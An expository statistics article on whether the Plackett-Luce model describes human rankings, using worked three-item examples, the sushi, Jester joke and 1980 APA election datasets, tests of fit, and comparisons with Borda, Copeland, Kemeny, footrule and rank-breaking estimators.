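# Does the Plackett-Luce model describe how people rank? Tests of fit and comparisons with aggregation methods

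## The model, the data and the aggregation methods

The Plackett-Luce model is a probability model for rankings of items such as dishes, candidates or racehorses. It gives each item a positive number, called its worth, and treats a ranking as a series of choices. A person picks a favourite from the full list, then from the remaining items, until none are left. The chance of picking an item at each step is its worth divided by the total worth of the items still available. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) lists marketing, transport, biology and natural language processing among the fields that use the model. *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Han and Xu, 2023) adds the fine-tuning of large language models.

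Such popularity is not evidence that people rank this way. Whether the model describes how people rank is two questions, one about the group and one about individuals. Suppose 5,000 people rank ten kinds of sushi and an analyst fits the model. The group question is whether the fitted worths put the ten kinds in a sensible order for the group as a whole. The individual question is whether the fitted model gives the right probability to each ranking that a person might hand in, so that a ranking with a predicted share of 2% turns up about 2% of the time. A restaurant that wants one list of popular dishes needs a good answer only to the group question. Anyone who wants to simulate voters, or to predict a stranger's fourth choice from the first three, also needs the probabilities to be right. The model can do well on the group question and badly on the individual one, as it does in a small invented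 election further down.

### From worths to rankings

Write $\alpha_i$ for the worth of item $i$. The probability that a person ranks $J$ items in the order $i_1, i_2, \dots, i_J$ is then

$$P(i_1 \succ i_2 \succ \dots \succ i_J) = \prod_{j=1}^{J} \frac{\alpha_{i_j}}{\alpha_{i_j} + \alpha_{i_{j+1}} + \dots + \alpha_{i_J}}.$$

Each factor is the probability of one pick, and its denominator adds up the worths of the items not yet picked. The last factor is always 1 because only one item remains. Multiplying every worth by the same positive number leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the ratios between worths matter. In *Modelling rankings in R*, Turner, van Etten and colleagues (2019) scale the worths to add up to one, which makes each worth the probability that its item comes first. In *Enumerative Theory for the Tsetlin Library*, Chatterjee, Diaconis and Kim (2023) describe the same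 process as drawing weighted balls, one for each item, from an urn. The balls are drawn one at a time without replacement, with chances proportional to weight.

The name joins two people. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 an axiom about single choices, and the statistician Robin Plackett derived the ranking formula in 1975. Luce's choice axiom holds that the odds of choosing one item over another do not depend on what else is available. In symbols, for any two items $a$ and $b$ and any set $S$ that contains them both,

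$$\frac{P(a \mid S)}{P(b \mid S)} = \frac{P(a \mid \{a,b\})}{P(b \mid \{a,b\})} = \frac{\alpha_a}{\alpha_b}.$$

Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a diner is three times as likely to order the salmon as the eel when those are the only dishes, the axiom requires the same odds when the menu has forty dishes, including six other kinds of salmon. Chatterjee and colleagues report widespread dissatisfaction with the axiom.

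Han and Xu separate the axiom from a further condition needed to produce a ranking. The person must fill the ranking from the top down, and each pick must depend only on which items remain, not on the order in which the others were picked. Either condition can fail while the other holds. For example, someone who ranks from the bottom up, crossing off the worst item first, could obey the axiom at every step and still produce rankings whose probabilities don't match any Plackett-Luce model.

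There is an equivalent account with no sequence of picks in it. Let each item have a utility $u_i = \log \alpha_i$. A person draws a private, noisy version of every utility at once,

$$U_i = u_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

and sorts the items from the highest $U_i$ to the lowest. A model of this kind is a random utility model. The idea predates Luce: Chatterjee and colleagues trace it to the psychologists Louis Thurstone and Charles Spearman, who gave the noise a normal distribution. John Yellott later noticed that if the noise terms are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution instead (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, for which $P(\varepsilon \le x) = e^{-e^{-x}}$), the sorted rankings follow Luce's formula exactly.

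The Plackett-Luce formula gives the probability of each finishing order in a race where item $i$'s running time is exponential with rate $\alpha_i$, so that items of high worth tend to finish early. The chance that item $i$ finishes first is $\alpha_i$ divided by the sum of the rates, which is the first factor of the formula. Exponential times are memoryless, so when the winner finishes, the time each of the others still has to run has the same distribution as it had at the start. Second place therefore goes to the winner of a new race among the remaining items, and the same reasoning applies to each later place. Minus the logarithm of item $i$'s running time equals $\log \alpha_i$ plus Gumbel noise.

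Any given ranking has the same probability under both accounts, so rankings alone cannot show which account people follow, if either. But the model's assumptions about a population are easier to see in the noisy-utility account. Everyone has the same underlying utilities, and the noise on one item is independent of the noise on another. "Noise" is a natural word for the psychophysical experiments that Chatterjee and colleagues describe, where subjects might order seven shades of red by brightness, because the same person would answer slightly differently on another day. In the data below, each person ranks once, and the noise term has to account for the whole difference between someone who loves sea urchin and someone who cannot stand it.

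### Sixty voters

Take three items, A, B and C, with worths 3, 2 and 1, and let 60 people rank them.

| Ranking | Probability | Expected voters out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3 | 20 |
| ACB | 3/6 × 1/3 = 1/6 | 10 |
| BAC | 2/6 × 3/4 = 1/4 | 15 |
| BCA | 2/6 × 1/4 = 1/12 | 5 |
| CAB | 1/6 × 3/5 = 1/10 | 6 |
| CBA | 1/6 × 2/5 = 1/15 | 4 |

Thirty voters put A first and twenty put B first, odds of 3 to 2. If C is removed from every ballot, A stands above B on 20 + 10 + 6 = 36 ballots and below it on 24, which is again 3 to 2. This illustrates the choice axiom, which holds for any subset of the items. The shortened rankings still follow a Plackett-Luce model with the same worths.

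The analyst has to estimate the worths from the rankings, usually by maximum likelihood, which chooses the worths that make the observed rankings most probable. The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the formula, summed over all voters. Its derivative with respect to the utility of one item, say A, is the number of stages at which voters chose A minus the sum, over all the stages at which A was available, of the model's probability of choosing A. Setting this derivative to zero for every item defines the estimate, so each item's observed number of stage wins equals its expected number.

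The table satisfies this condition. A wins the first stage 30 times. It wins the second stage 15 times after B was picked first and 6 times after C was picked first, for 51 wins in all. The expected number is also 51. Each of the 60 voters picks A first with probability 1/2, which gives 30. The 20 who picked B first choose A next with probability 3/4, which gives 15, and the 10 who picked C first choose A next with probability 3/5, which gives 6. Han and Xu prove a general version of the condition, which also covers ballots that stop partway down. They note that with three or more items the expected number depends on the observed rankings too, because earlier picks determine which items are left for later ones.

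The worths are easy to estimate in practice, because the log-likelihood of complete rankings has a single maximum. An algorithm can find it by adjusting the worths until observed and expected wins agree. Turner and colleagues fitted the model to 5,000 sushi rankings in about 1.4 seconds. A problem arises when an item never beats another, because its estimated worth then falls to zero. For example, four drivers in the 2002 NASCAR season finished last in every race they entered. Turner and colleagues' software avoids this problem by giving every item half a win and half a loss against an imaginary competitor. This pulls all the worths slightly towards equality, but the effect is weak when there are thousands of rankings.

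The fitting condition constrains only one total per item, however, so different sets of rankings can produce the same estimate. Suppose a different 60 voters had ranked the items ABC 15 times, ACB 15, BAC 20, BCA 0, CAB 1 and CBA 9. A would still have 51 stage wins, B 44 and C 25. The expected totals would also be the same, so the maximum likelihood estimate would again be 3, 2 and 1. The group ranking would still be A, B, C, and the predicted first-choice shares would match the data exactly. But the expected counts under the model would be five for BCA, which no voter chose, and four for CBA, which nine chose, and an analyst could not detect this misfit from the fitted worths alone.

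### Where the rankings come from

Most of the evidence on how well the Plackett-Luce model describes preferences relies on a few public datasets. People gave their answers in different ways across these datasets, which affects what a good or bad fit would mean.

**Sushi.** Toshihiro Kamishima surveyed 5,000 people about sushi. PrefLib, an online library of preference data, provides the results in three forms on its page *Sushi Data* (2014). Researchers who need complete rankings use the form in which every respondent ranked the same ten kinds in strict order. The other two cover a hundred kinds, one with strict orders and one with scores from 0 to 4.

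The ten-item rankings are the cleanest data here because the respondents ranked the items themselves, so the rankings didn't have to be derived from other responses. But a strict order allows no ties, so a person who is indifferent between the items in sixth, seventh and eighth place must still order them, and much of the lower half of a ranking may be arbitrary. PrefLib also warns that it converted the data incorrectly at first and corrected the error only in January 2016, so any results based on earlier downloads are worth rechecking.

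Ten items have 3,628,800 possible orders. Turner and colleagues count 4,926 distinct rankings among the 5,000, so nearly every person's ranking is unique. If people had ordered the sushi at random, there would have been about three repeats. There are 74, so people's tastes are somewhat similar. Comparing the observed and predicted counts of each ranking, as with the 60 voters, can't test the model here because nearly all the observed counts are 0 or 1. A test on these data has to use summaries, such as how often one kind of sushi is ranked above another, or predictions of held-out rankings.

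**Jokes.** Jester was a website at the University of California, Berkeley, that recommended jokes. *Eigentaste* (Goldberg, Roeder and colleagues, 2001) describes how it collected ratings. Visitors read each joke and rated it by clicking on a horizontal bar, on which the system could distinguish about 200 positions. Everyone first rated the same "gauge set" of jokes. Jester used those ratings to recommend more jokes, which visitors also rated. The version that opened in March 1999 had 100 jokes, ten of them in the gauge set.

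*Jester 1* (kidzik, 2011) describes a public file of over 4.1 million ratings from 73,421 users, collected between April 1999 and May 2003 on a scale from −10 to +10. Users rated about 56 jokes each on average, and only the ten gauge jokes have ratings from almost everyone. Many analysts use a smaller extract. The one in *Jester*, a data file that comes with the recommenderlab software package, has 1,810,455 ratings from 24,983 users, or about 72 per user.

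Nobody in these data ranked anything. A ranking appears only when an analyst sorts a user's ratings, and the sorting does some damage:

- It throws away distance. A joke at 9.3 and a joke at 9.0 are about three clickable positions apart, which may be no more than an unsteady hand, yet the ranking records a clear preference, just as it would for 9.3 against −8.
- It has to deal with ties. One of the first ten users in the file gave three of the first nine jokes exactly 3.01 and another three exactly 5.15. An analyst can break such ties at random, which adds noise of precisely the kind the model expects, or drop the users who have them, which favours people who click with care. A third way is to fit an extended model with ties as an outcome in their own right, such as the one Turner and colleagues provide.
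- It inherits the gaps. The jokes a user rated beyond the gauge set are largely jokes that Jester expected the user to like, so they are no random sample.

The model can handle a ranking of a subset by including only the jokes that the user rated in the denominators. But the gaps still matter, because Jester used the earlier ratings to choose the later jokes. This would do no harm if every user's tastes were shared utilities plus independent noise, since the earlier ratings would then carry no information about the later ones. Jester could only work because they do carry such information. Goldberg and colleagues found that two underlying patterns accounted for half of the variance in ratings of the gauge jokes, whereas the figure for ten or more unrelated jokes would be about a fifth at most. Some of that will be a difference between generous and grudging raters, which sorting removes. The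 rest is correlated taste, which the model can't represent.

Restricting the analysis to the gauge jokes avoids the gaps but introduces a different bias. Goldberg and colleagues chose the gauge jokes for the first version of the site partly because their ratings had high variance, so jokes that divide people may be over-represented. Keeping only the users who rated all 100 jokes biases the sample towards persistent users.

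One advantage of Jester as a test is that its users judged each joke separately and the jokes were sorted afterwards, almost exactly as the noisy-utility account describes. No Jester user picked jokes successively from a shrinking set, as the other account describes.

**Psychologists.** In 1980 members of the American Psychological Association elected a president by ranking five candidates. Candidates A and C were research psychologists, D and E were clinical psychologists, and B was a community psychologist, according to the notes to the *APA* data file in the Rankcluster software package. Members cast 15,449 ballots, of which 5,738 ranked all five candidates. Candidate C won, according to PLMIX's *d_apa*, a data file that includes all the ballots, even those that rank only one, two or three candidates.

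Five candidates can be ranked in only 120 orders, so the complete ballots average nearly 48 per order. That is enough to compare observed and predicted counts for each ranking, so this old election matters more in tests of fit than its subject would suggest.

Using only the complete ballots may introduce selection bias. They make up 37% of the total, and the voters who filled them in may well differ from the rest, for example by knowing more about the candidates or caring more about keeping a particular one out. An analyst can instead include the short ballots, which the model handles easily by ending the product after the last name on the ballot and keeping the unlisted candidates in every denominator. This assumes that a voter who stopped after two names would have ranked the other three below them, and that the decision to stop is unrelated to the voter's tastes. A research psychologist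 who listed only A and C is a fairly obvious counterexample.

A ballot, whether complete or short, may also differ from a member's true preferences, because the member may rank a strong rival last for tactical reasons. The candidates came from rival branches of the profession, so it is a strong assumption that all voters share one set of worths. Later analysts have tried mixture models, which give each group of voters its own set.

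### Group rankings without probabilities

Sorting items by their fitted worth in the Plackett-Luce model gives a group ranking. Older methods produce one without a probability model, and they are the natural baseline for judging the model's ranking. Five of them come up repeatedly in the comparisons.

*Plurality* orders the items by how many people put them first. It ignores everything below the top line of the ballot.

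The *Borda count* orders the items by average position. Among the 60 voters in the table, A averages 1.65, B about 1.93 and C about 2.42.

*Copeland's method* compares every pair of items. The item that more people rank higher wins the comparison, and the method orders items by wins minus losses. The margin of victory does not matter, so A's 36 to 24 win over B in the table counts the same as a 31 to 29 win would.

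The Kendall distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they order differently. The *Kemeny ranking* is the order with the smallest total Kendall distance to all the ballots. For the 60 voters, it is ABC, with a total distance of 24 + 15 + 20 = 59, and the runner-up, BAC, has 71. The Mallows model uses the same distance to assign probabilities to rankings. Finding a Kemeny ranking by trying every order is feasible for ten kinds of sushi but not for a hundred jokes, where analysts have to use more efficient searches or accept an approximation.

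*Spearman's footrule* measures disagreement by position instead of by pairs. It sums the absolute differences between each item's position on the ballot and its position in the proposed group ranking. Footrule aggregation picks the group ranking with the smallest total over all voters. Unlike Kemeny's problem, this one stays easy with many items, because it only requires matching items to positions so that the total difference is as small as possible.

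None of these methods assigns probabilities to ballots, so they can be compared with the model only on the order they return, not on how many BCA voters to expect. For the 60 voters in the table, all five return A, B, C, the same order as the worths. They return it again for the altered electorate, which has no BCA voters and more CBA voters than the model predicts. Plurality, Borda and the footrule must return the same order for both electorates because they use only the number of voters who put each item in each position, and those numbers are identical. Copeland and Kemeny use pairwise comparisons, and their order does not change because A still leads B, although the margin shrinks from 36–24 to 31–29.

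## What the model permits and what it rules out

The two invented electorates of 60 voters have the same fitted worths, and every aggregation method ranks their items in the same order. Only the original electorate follows the Plackett-Luce model. To tell such electorates apart, an analyst needs predictions of the model that can be tested against the ballots. The model makes many of these because it has very few adjustable parameters.

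### Few worths, many rankings

Five candidates have 120 possible orders. An unrestricted distribution gives each order its own probability, and 119 of these are free because all 120 must add up to one. The Plackett-Luce model has five worths, of which four are free because only their ratios matter. For the ten kinds of sushi, the model has 9 free worths, while the unrestricted distribution has 3,628,799 free probabilities. Marden (2017), in *Notes on Statistical Models for Ranking Data*, calls the unrestricted distribution the saturated model and uses it as one of two benchmarks, along with the uniform distribution, which makes every order equally likely and has no parameters. A test of fit measures how much worse a model fits the data than the saturated model does.

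With three items, the model imposes exactly three restrictions, one for each possible first choice, because there are five free probabilities and two free worths. Among voters who share a first choice, the odds between the other two items for second place must equal the odds between them for first place in the whole electorate. The original 60 voters put A first 30 times, B 20 times and C 10 times. The voters who put A first should therefore split 2 to 1 between B and C for second place, and they do, by 20 to 10. Those who put B first split 15 to 5 between A and C, which matches 30 to 10, and those who put C first split 6 to 4 between A and B, which matches 30 to 20.

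The altered electorate has the same first choices, but its splits are 15 to 15, 20 to 0 and 1 to 9, so it breaks all three restrictions. Marden gives Plackett's general version of the rule, in which the odds between two remaining items for the next place equal their odds for first place, however many places a voter has already filled.

### Pairwise odds multiply

Checks of this kind use fewer ballots the further down the ranking they go. Pairwise comparisons can use every complete ballot, because each one orders every pair.

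The race account gives the pairwise probabilities at once. Whether A's runner finishes before B's has nothing to do with the other runners, so A ranks above B with probability $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the worths. The odds are $a/b$, and odds of this form multiply along a chain:

$$\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} \times \frac{P(B \succ C)}{P(C \succ B)} = \frac{a}{b} \times \frac{b}{c} = \frac{a}{c} = \frac{P(A \succ C)}{P(C \succ A)}.$$

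In the original electorate, A beats B by 36 to 24, B beats C by 40 to 20, and A beats C by 45 to 15. The odds are 1.5, 2 and 3, and the third is the product of the first two, as the rule requires. In the altered electorate, the counts are 31 to 29, 35 to 25 and 50 to 10. The first two odds multiply to about 1.5, but the odds for A over C are 5.

Ten kinds of sushi form 45 pairs. The model fits all 45 pairwise shares with nine free worth parameters, which leaves 36 independent restrictions. With 5,000 ballots, the standard error of each share is at most 0.7 percentage points, so even modest violations should be detectable.

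Mao, Azari Soufiani and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment*, trace the rule to an assumption about noise. The pairwise probability depends only on the difference between two utilities because every item's utility has noise of the same variance. That is a strange thing to assume about sea urchin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75% of diners prefer tuna to squid, and that sea urchin lies between the two in average appeal but some diners adore it and others can't eat it. Its wide spread pulls every comparison with it towards an even split, so perhaps 56% prefer tuna to sea urchin and 56% prefer sea urchin to squid. Each of those odds is about 1.27, and their product is about 1.6, while the odds for tuna over squid are 3. No choice of worths can produce these numbers. A random utility model with normal noise can, if it gives each item its own variance:

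$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{u_A - u_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of the noise.

The exact shape of the noise probably matters much less. Marden conjectures that when items differ only in their average utility, all reasonable noise distributions give about the same choice probabilities, so in most experiments nobody could tell Gumbel noise from normal noise by the choices alone. If that is right, a clear violation of the product rule points to unequal spread, correlated tastes or distinct groups of people, and changing the shape of the noise won't account for it.

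Rankings that don't fit the model can also easily satisfy the rule by accident. If 30 voters rank ABC and 30 rank CBA, every pair splits evenly and the rule holds exactly, since 1 × 1 = 1. But under the model, pairs split evenly only when all three worths are equal, and then the expected count is ten voters for each of the six possible orders, not 30 for each of two.

### A single peak

Those two camps appear as two peaks in the distribution. *Learning Unbiased Permutations via Flow Matching* (Min and Gomes, 2026) proves in a few lines that a Plackett-Luce distribution can have only one peak.

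Take any ranking in which some item X stands directly above an item Y of greater worth. Write $x$ and $y$ for their worths, so $x < y$, and $r$ for the total worth of everything below them. Now exchange the two and leave the rest alone. The numerators in the formula are the same numbers in a different order. Only one denominator changes, the one for the second of the two picks, where it was $y + r$ and becomes $x + r$. Hence

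$$\frac{P(\dots, X, Y, \dots)}{P(\dots, Y, X, \dots)} = \frac{x + r}{y + r} < 1,$$

and the exchange raises the probability. Every ranking except the worth order contains at least one such pair of neighbours. From any starting point it is therefore possible to climb to the worth order by exchanges that each raise the probability. Starting from the bottom of the table of 60 voters, the path through CBA, BCA, BAC and ABC has 4, 5, 15 and 20 voters. Chatterjee and colleagues had proved the same monotonicity earlier, and it also makes the reverse of the worth order the least likely ranking.

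Two opposed groups produce two peaks in the distribution of rankings if each group is concentrated enough around its own ranking. No worths can reproduce both peaks, and the best fit can be very poor. For the 30 ABC and 30 CBA voters, B has 60 stage wins, because everyone picks it second, and A and C have 30 each. The maximum likelihood estimate is a worth of 1 for A and C and $\sqrt{2}$ for B. Under these worths, about 25 of the 60 voters would be expected to put B first, but none do. Only about 21 would be expected to submit ABC or CBA, but all 60 did. B has the highest worth in the fitted model, while plurality ranks it last.

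Min and Gomes ran a larger version of this on artificial data. They drew rankings of six, eight or ten items from two Mallows groups with opposite central rankings, where the size of each group depended on background features. They trained a neural network to predict Plackett-Luce worths from those features. Its share of rankings nearer to each centre was off by 7 to 13 percentage points, and many of the rankings it generated fell between the two groups. A mixture of four Plackett-Luce models was off by about one point, close to the sampling error, because it can put separate components on the two centres.

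Even a small faction creates a second peak if its ranking is more common than every ranking that differs from it by one swap of adjacent candidates. With five candidates, each ranking has only four such neighbours, and the psychologists cast enough complete ballots for an analyst to look for second peaks directly. Finding only one peak doesn't prove that the voters form a single group, because groups with mildly different preferences can blend into one peak.

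### Why the aggregation methods agree

The exchange argument also works for items that are not neighbours. Suppose X is in place $i$, Y is in a lower place $j$, and Y again has the greater worth. Exchanging them changes the denominators only at stages $i+1$ to $j$. At those stages the voter has still to pick X instead of Y, so each denominator shrinks by $y - x$ and the probability of the ranking rises. In the table, for example, 10 voters chose ACB and 5 chose BCA, which exchanges A and B. Whatever places the other items occupy, the item of greater worth is more likely to take the better of the two places left. Marden calls this property complete consensus.

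If A has greater worth than B, any ranking that places A above B is more likely than the same ranking with the two swapped. This is enough to show that all five aggregation methods return the worth order in a large enough sample.

- *Plurality.* Each ranking with A first has a partner with B first, and the partner is less likely. A therefore gets more first places.
- *Borda count.* Within each matched pair of rankings, A has the better place in the likelier one, so its average position is better.
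- *Copeland's method.* A ranks above B on more than half the ballots. The same holds for every pair, so each item beats all the items of lower worth and loses to all those of higher worth.
- *Kemeny ranking.* The total Kendall distance is a sum over pairs of the number of voters who disagree with the proposed order. The worth order sides with the majority on every pair, so no other order can have a smaller total.
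- *Spearman's footrule.* The matching also shows that A is likelier than B to be among the top $k$, for every $k$ short of the full list. Moving an item from place $k$ to place $k+1$ in the proposed ranking changes its expected distance by $2P(\text{top } k) - 1$, so moving A down costs more than moving B down. Any proposal with B above A therefore improves when the two trade places.

How large is "large enough" depends on how close the worths are. Suppose one of ten items has a worth of 1.1 and the others have a worth of 1. The better item beats any given rival on 52.4% of ballots. A majority will rank the rival higher in about three in ten samples of 100 ballots, but in fewer than one in a thousand samples of 5,000. Plurality is much less reliable because only about a fifth of voters put either of the two items first, and it still orders them wrongly in about 6% of samples of 5,000. A single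 disagreement between plurality and Borda over two closely matched items is therefore weak evidence against the model.

A disagreement between aggregation methods that is too large for sampling error contradicts the model. In Marden's example, 55% of people rank ABC and 45% rank CBA. Plurality returns A, C, B, because nobody puts B first, while Borda, Copeland and Kemeny return A, B, C. Collecting more ballots from the same population would not remove this disagreement.

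Agreement among the methods supports the model far less, because many other models imply it too. Marden lists several models with complete consensus, including the Mallows model, its relatives based on other distances such as the footrule, and random utility models with independent normal noise of equal variance. The altered electorate shows that the methods can agree even without complete consensus. All five return A, B, C, although BAC has more voters than ABC (20 against 15) and CBA has more than CAB (9 against 1). Agreement therefore gives an analyst good reason to trust the group ranking, but shows almost nothing about the probabilities of individual rankings.

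### Best first or worst first

Complete consensus treats the top and bottom of a ranking alike, but the Plackett-Luce formula does not, because it models a ranking as a series of picks from best to worst. The same kind of formula could describe someone who instead strikes out the worst remaining item each time, with a "badness" number for each item in place of its worth. Luce proved in 1959 that with three or more items the two formulas never give the same distribution unless all rankings are equally likely.

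Marden's short proof starts with two items. The chance that A ranks above B is $a/(a+b)$ by the best-first formula. By the worst-first formula it is B's badness divided by the sum of the two badnesses. These can agree for every pair only if each item's badness is one divided by its worth, up to a common multiple. Now take three items and scale the worths so that $a = 1$. The probability of ABC is

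$$\frac{1}{1+b+c} \cdot \frac{b}{b+c} \quad \text{best first, and} \quad \frac{1/c}{1 + 1/b + 1/c} \cdot \frac{1/b}{1 + 1/b} \quad \text{worst first.}$$

The two expressions are equal only if $c = b^2$. The same calculation for ACB gives $b = c^2$. The only positive numbers that satisfy both are $b = c = 1$, which makes all the worths equal. With more items, the argument applies to any three of them.

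If the worths are 3, 2 and 1, the badnesses are in the ratio 2 to 3 to 6. The expected numbers of voters out of 60 are as follows:

| Ranking | Picking the best first | Striking out the worst first |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 20 | 19.6 |
| ACB | 10 | 12.3 |
| BAC | 15 | 13.1 |
| BCA | 5 | 7.3 |
| CAB | 6 | 4.1 |
| CBA | 4 | 3.6 |

Both columns give the same pairwise results (36 to 24, 40 to 20 and 45 to 15) but differ in how the pairwise preferences combine. Pairwise comparisons alone therefore cannot show which way people rank, even with unlimited data.

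In the noisy-utility account, direction matters because the Gumbel distribution is asymmetric. Its long right tail produces the best-first model, and its mirror image produces the worst-first model. Normal noise is symmetric, so models that use it have no preferred direction, and neither does the Mallows model. Marden concludes that Luce's axiom is much stronger than it looks, because anyone who accepts it for choosing the best item must reject it for choosing the worst.

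The result also matters in practice. Ragain and Ugander (2019), in *Choosing to Rank*, point out that the original description of the sushi data had the order of preference backwards. Fitting the model to reversed rankings changes the fit as well as the direction of the group ranking, because the reversed model is a different family of distributions.

### Successive choices without the axiom

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that people build a ranking through successive independent choices and that those choices obey Luce's axiom. In a 1991 classification, Critchlow, Fligner and Verducci studied models that keep the first assumption without requiring the second. They call a distribution L-decomposable if the probability of a ranking is a product of choice probabilities, one for each stage, that depend only on the set of items still available. Within each set, the choice probabilities can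 be anything. Marden uses this classification, as do Ragain and Ugander.

That is a much larger family. A set of $k$ items has $k-1$ free choice probabilities, so the total over all the sets that can arise with $m$ items is $1 + (m-2)2^{m-1}$. For five candidates the total is 49, compared with 4 for the model and 119 for the saturated model. For ten kinds of sushi it is 4,097. For three items it is 5, the same as for the saturated model, and successive choices can produce any distribution over three items. They can therefore produce the altered electorate's distribution, so its misfit is due entirely to a failure of the axiom.

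With four or more items, the assumption of successive choice by itself restricts how people can rank. Once a voter has filled the top places, the order of the remaining items can depend on which items are in those places but not on how the voter arranged them. In the psychologists' election, some members' top two were A, a research psychologist, and D, a clinician. Under successive choice, those who put A first must order the other three candidates in the same proportions as those who put D first. But members who put A first may well be researchers, who would tend to place C, the other researcher, above the clinician E, while members who put D first would tend to do the opposite. If so, no table of choice probabilities, however large, can reproduce their ballots.

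The condition is symmetric because it requires the order of the top items and the order of the bottom items to be independent, given which items are on top. Any distribution built by repeatedly picking the best item can therefore also be built by repeatedly striking out the worst, with different choice probabilities. Only the axiom depends on whether the ranking is built from the top or the bottom. Ragain and Ugander present a Plackett-Luce model on four items that they believe no process of elimination can match. However, their example compares the probabilities of two whole rankings instead of the conditional probabilities that the definition calls for, which are equal.

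In the Mallows model, a ranking is built by successive choices that break the axiom. Ragain and Ugander describe its choice rule, in which an item's chance of being picked falls by a constant factor for each available item above it in the central ranking. Suppose the central ranking is ABC and the factor is one half. The chances of first place are then in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1, so A is four times as likely as C to come first. If B is picked first, A is only twice as likely as C to be picked next, because B no longer stands between them. The choices are independent, but the odds between A and C depend on whether B is available, which the axiom forbids. The pairwise odds also break the product rule, since they are 2 for A over B and 2 for B over C, but 3.2 rather than 4 for A over C.

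Random utility models usually violate the assumption that each choice depends only on which items remain. In these models, a person draws one noisy utility for each item and sorts the items by utility, so the first pick carries information about the draws that decide the later ones. Marden notes that most such models are not L-decomposable, and he is inclined to regard the Gumbel exception as "a bit of a fluke".

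These failures need different repairs. If the odds for the next place depend on which items remain, an analyst can still model the ranking as successive choices but let the odds vary with the available set, as the contextual repeated selection model does. Such dependence would not be surprising, since experimenters have also found violations of the axiom in single choices. If the odds depend on the order in which a voter picked the earlier items, the model has to let voters differ, for instance by treating them as a mixture of groups. A richer choice rule is not enough in this case, because the earlier picks give information about the voter.

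## Comparing group rankings on sushi, jokes and association ballots

Khetan and Oh used group rankings to test directly whether the Plackett-Luce model is right for the sushi data. They compared the order of the ten kinds of sushi by fitted worth with the orders from the Borda count and Spearman's footrule. A comparison of orders can't settle whether the model is right. Their numbers do include a hint against it, which they don't discuss. One column of the numbers is also probably wrong.

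Three of their five methods estimate worths, and two of those three work from pairwise comparisons instead of whole rankings.

### Breaking rankings into pairs

Maximum likelihood takes little computation for complete rankings and for ballots that stop partway down. It can take much more when the order of the higher-ranked items is unknown. If an analyst knows only which item came tenth and which nine came above it, the likelihood is a sum over all 362,880 orders in which the person could have picked those nine.

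Rank-breaking avoids the sum by splitting each ranking into pairwise comparisons, pooling them, and fitting the worths as if every comparison came from a different person. Han and Xu note that this ignores the dependence among comparisons from the same ranking.

The choice of comparisons matters more. Among the 60 voters with worths 3, 2 and 1, A ranks above C on 45 ballots and below it on 15, which matches the 3 to 1 odds that the worths imply. If the analyst keeps only comparisons between neighbours on the ballot, 36 ballots compare A with C, and A is ahead on 25 of them, so the odds fall to about 2.3 to 1. Collecting more ballots would not correct this error, which makes the estimator inconsistent. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013), prove that breaking rankings into neighbouring pairs is inconsistent unless all the worths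 are equal.

*Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) gives the general rule for consistency. An analyst who compares the item in a given position with one item ranked below it must compare it with all the items ranked below it, and weight those comparisons equally. "Full breaking", which uses every pair, satisfies this rule when the rankings are complete. It can violate the rule when they are partial, because which pairs can be compared depends on how the person ranked the items. This is why Khetan and Oh call full breaking inconsistent for partial rankings, while Azari Soufiani and colleagues prove it consistent for complete ones.

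Khetan and Oh's own method, data-driven rank-breaking, uses items that are known to rank above or below every other item, and compares each with the items below it. If someone names a favourite, then three items in no particular order, then a fifth and a sixth, the favourite yields five comparisons and the fifth item yields one. Each comparison is weighted by one divided by the number of items ranked below the favourite or the fifth item, so the favourite's five comparisons together count as much as the fifth item's one.

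Khetan and Oh's weights have a large effect on complete rankings. With ten kinds of sushi, full breaking draws nine comparisons from the first pick and one from the ninth, so the first pick counts nine times as much as the ninth. The weights make every pick count equally.

Full breaking also has a close relationship with the Borda count. If an analyst fits the worths to all the pairs by maximum likelihood, each item's number of pairwise wins must equal its expected number, which for $n$ complete ballots is

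$$n\sum_{j \neq i} \frac{\alpha_i}{\alpha_i + \alpha_j}.$$

An item with more worth has more expected wins, so the fitted worths rank the items by their pairwise wins. An item gets one pairwise win for every item below it on each ballot, which is also how Borda awards points. Fitting the model this way therefore always produces the Borda order, so agreement with Borda is not evidence for or against the model.

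The method of moments, which Azari Soufiani and colleagues apply to the same pairs, replaces the likelihood with a set of balance equations. Write $s_{ij}$ for the share of ballots that place $i$ above $j$. The estimated worths must satisfy, for every item $i$,

$$\sum_{j \neq i} s_{ij}\,\alpha_j = \alpha_i \sum_{j \neq i} s_{ji}.$$

Under the model, $s_{ij} = \alpha_i/(\alpha_i+\alpha_j)$, so $s_{ij}\alpha_j$ and $s_{ji}\alpha_i$ both equal $\alpha_i\alpha_j/(\alpha_i+\alpha_j)$, and the two sides of the equation match for every pair of items. For item A among the 60 voters, the left side is 0.6 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.95 and the right side is 3 × (0.4 + 0.25) = 1.95. These equations are linear, so a computer can solve them in one step. The method ran much faster than maximum likelihood in the paper's experiments.

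### The sushi test

Khetan and Oh scored each method by how well its group ranking agreed with the individual rankings. Their measure, the Kendall correlation, is one minus twice the share of pairs that the group ranking and a person order differently, averaged over people. It is 1 for perfect agreement and averages 0 for a group ranking chosen at random. They used both complete rankings and shortened ones without the order below second or fifth place.

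| Rankings used | Plackett-Luce, maximum likelihood | Data-driven rank-breaking | Method of moments | Borda count | Spearman's footrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 complete | 0.306 | 0.291 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.159 |
| 5,000 complete | 0.309 | 0.309 | 0.315 | 0.315 | 0.079 |
| 5,000, top five in order | 0.217 | 0.200 | 0.217 | 0.295 | 0.152 |
| 5,000, top two in order | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.201 | 0.200 | 0.113 |

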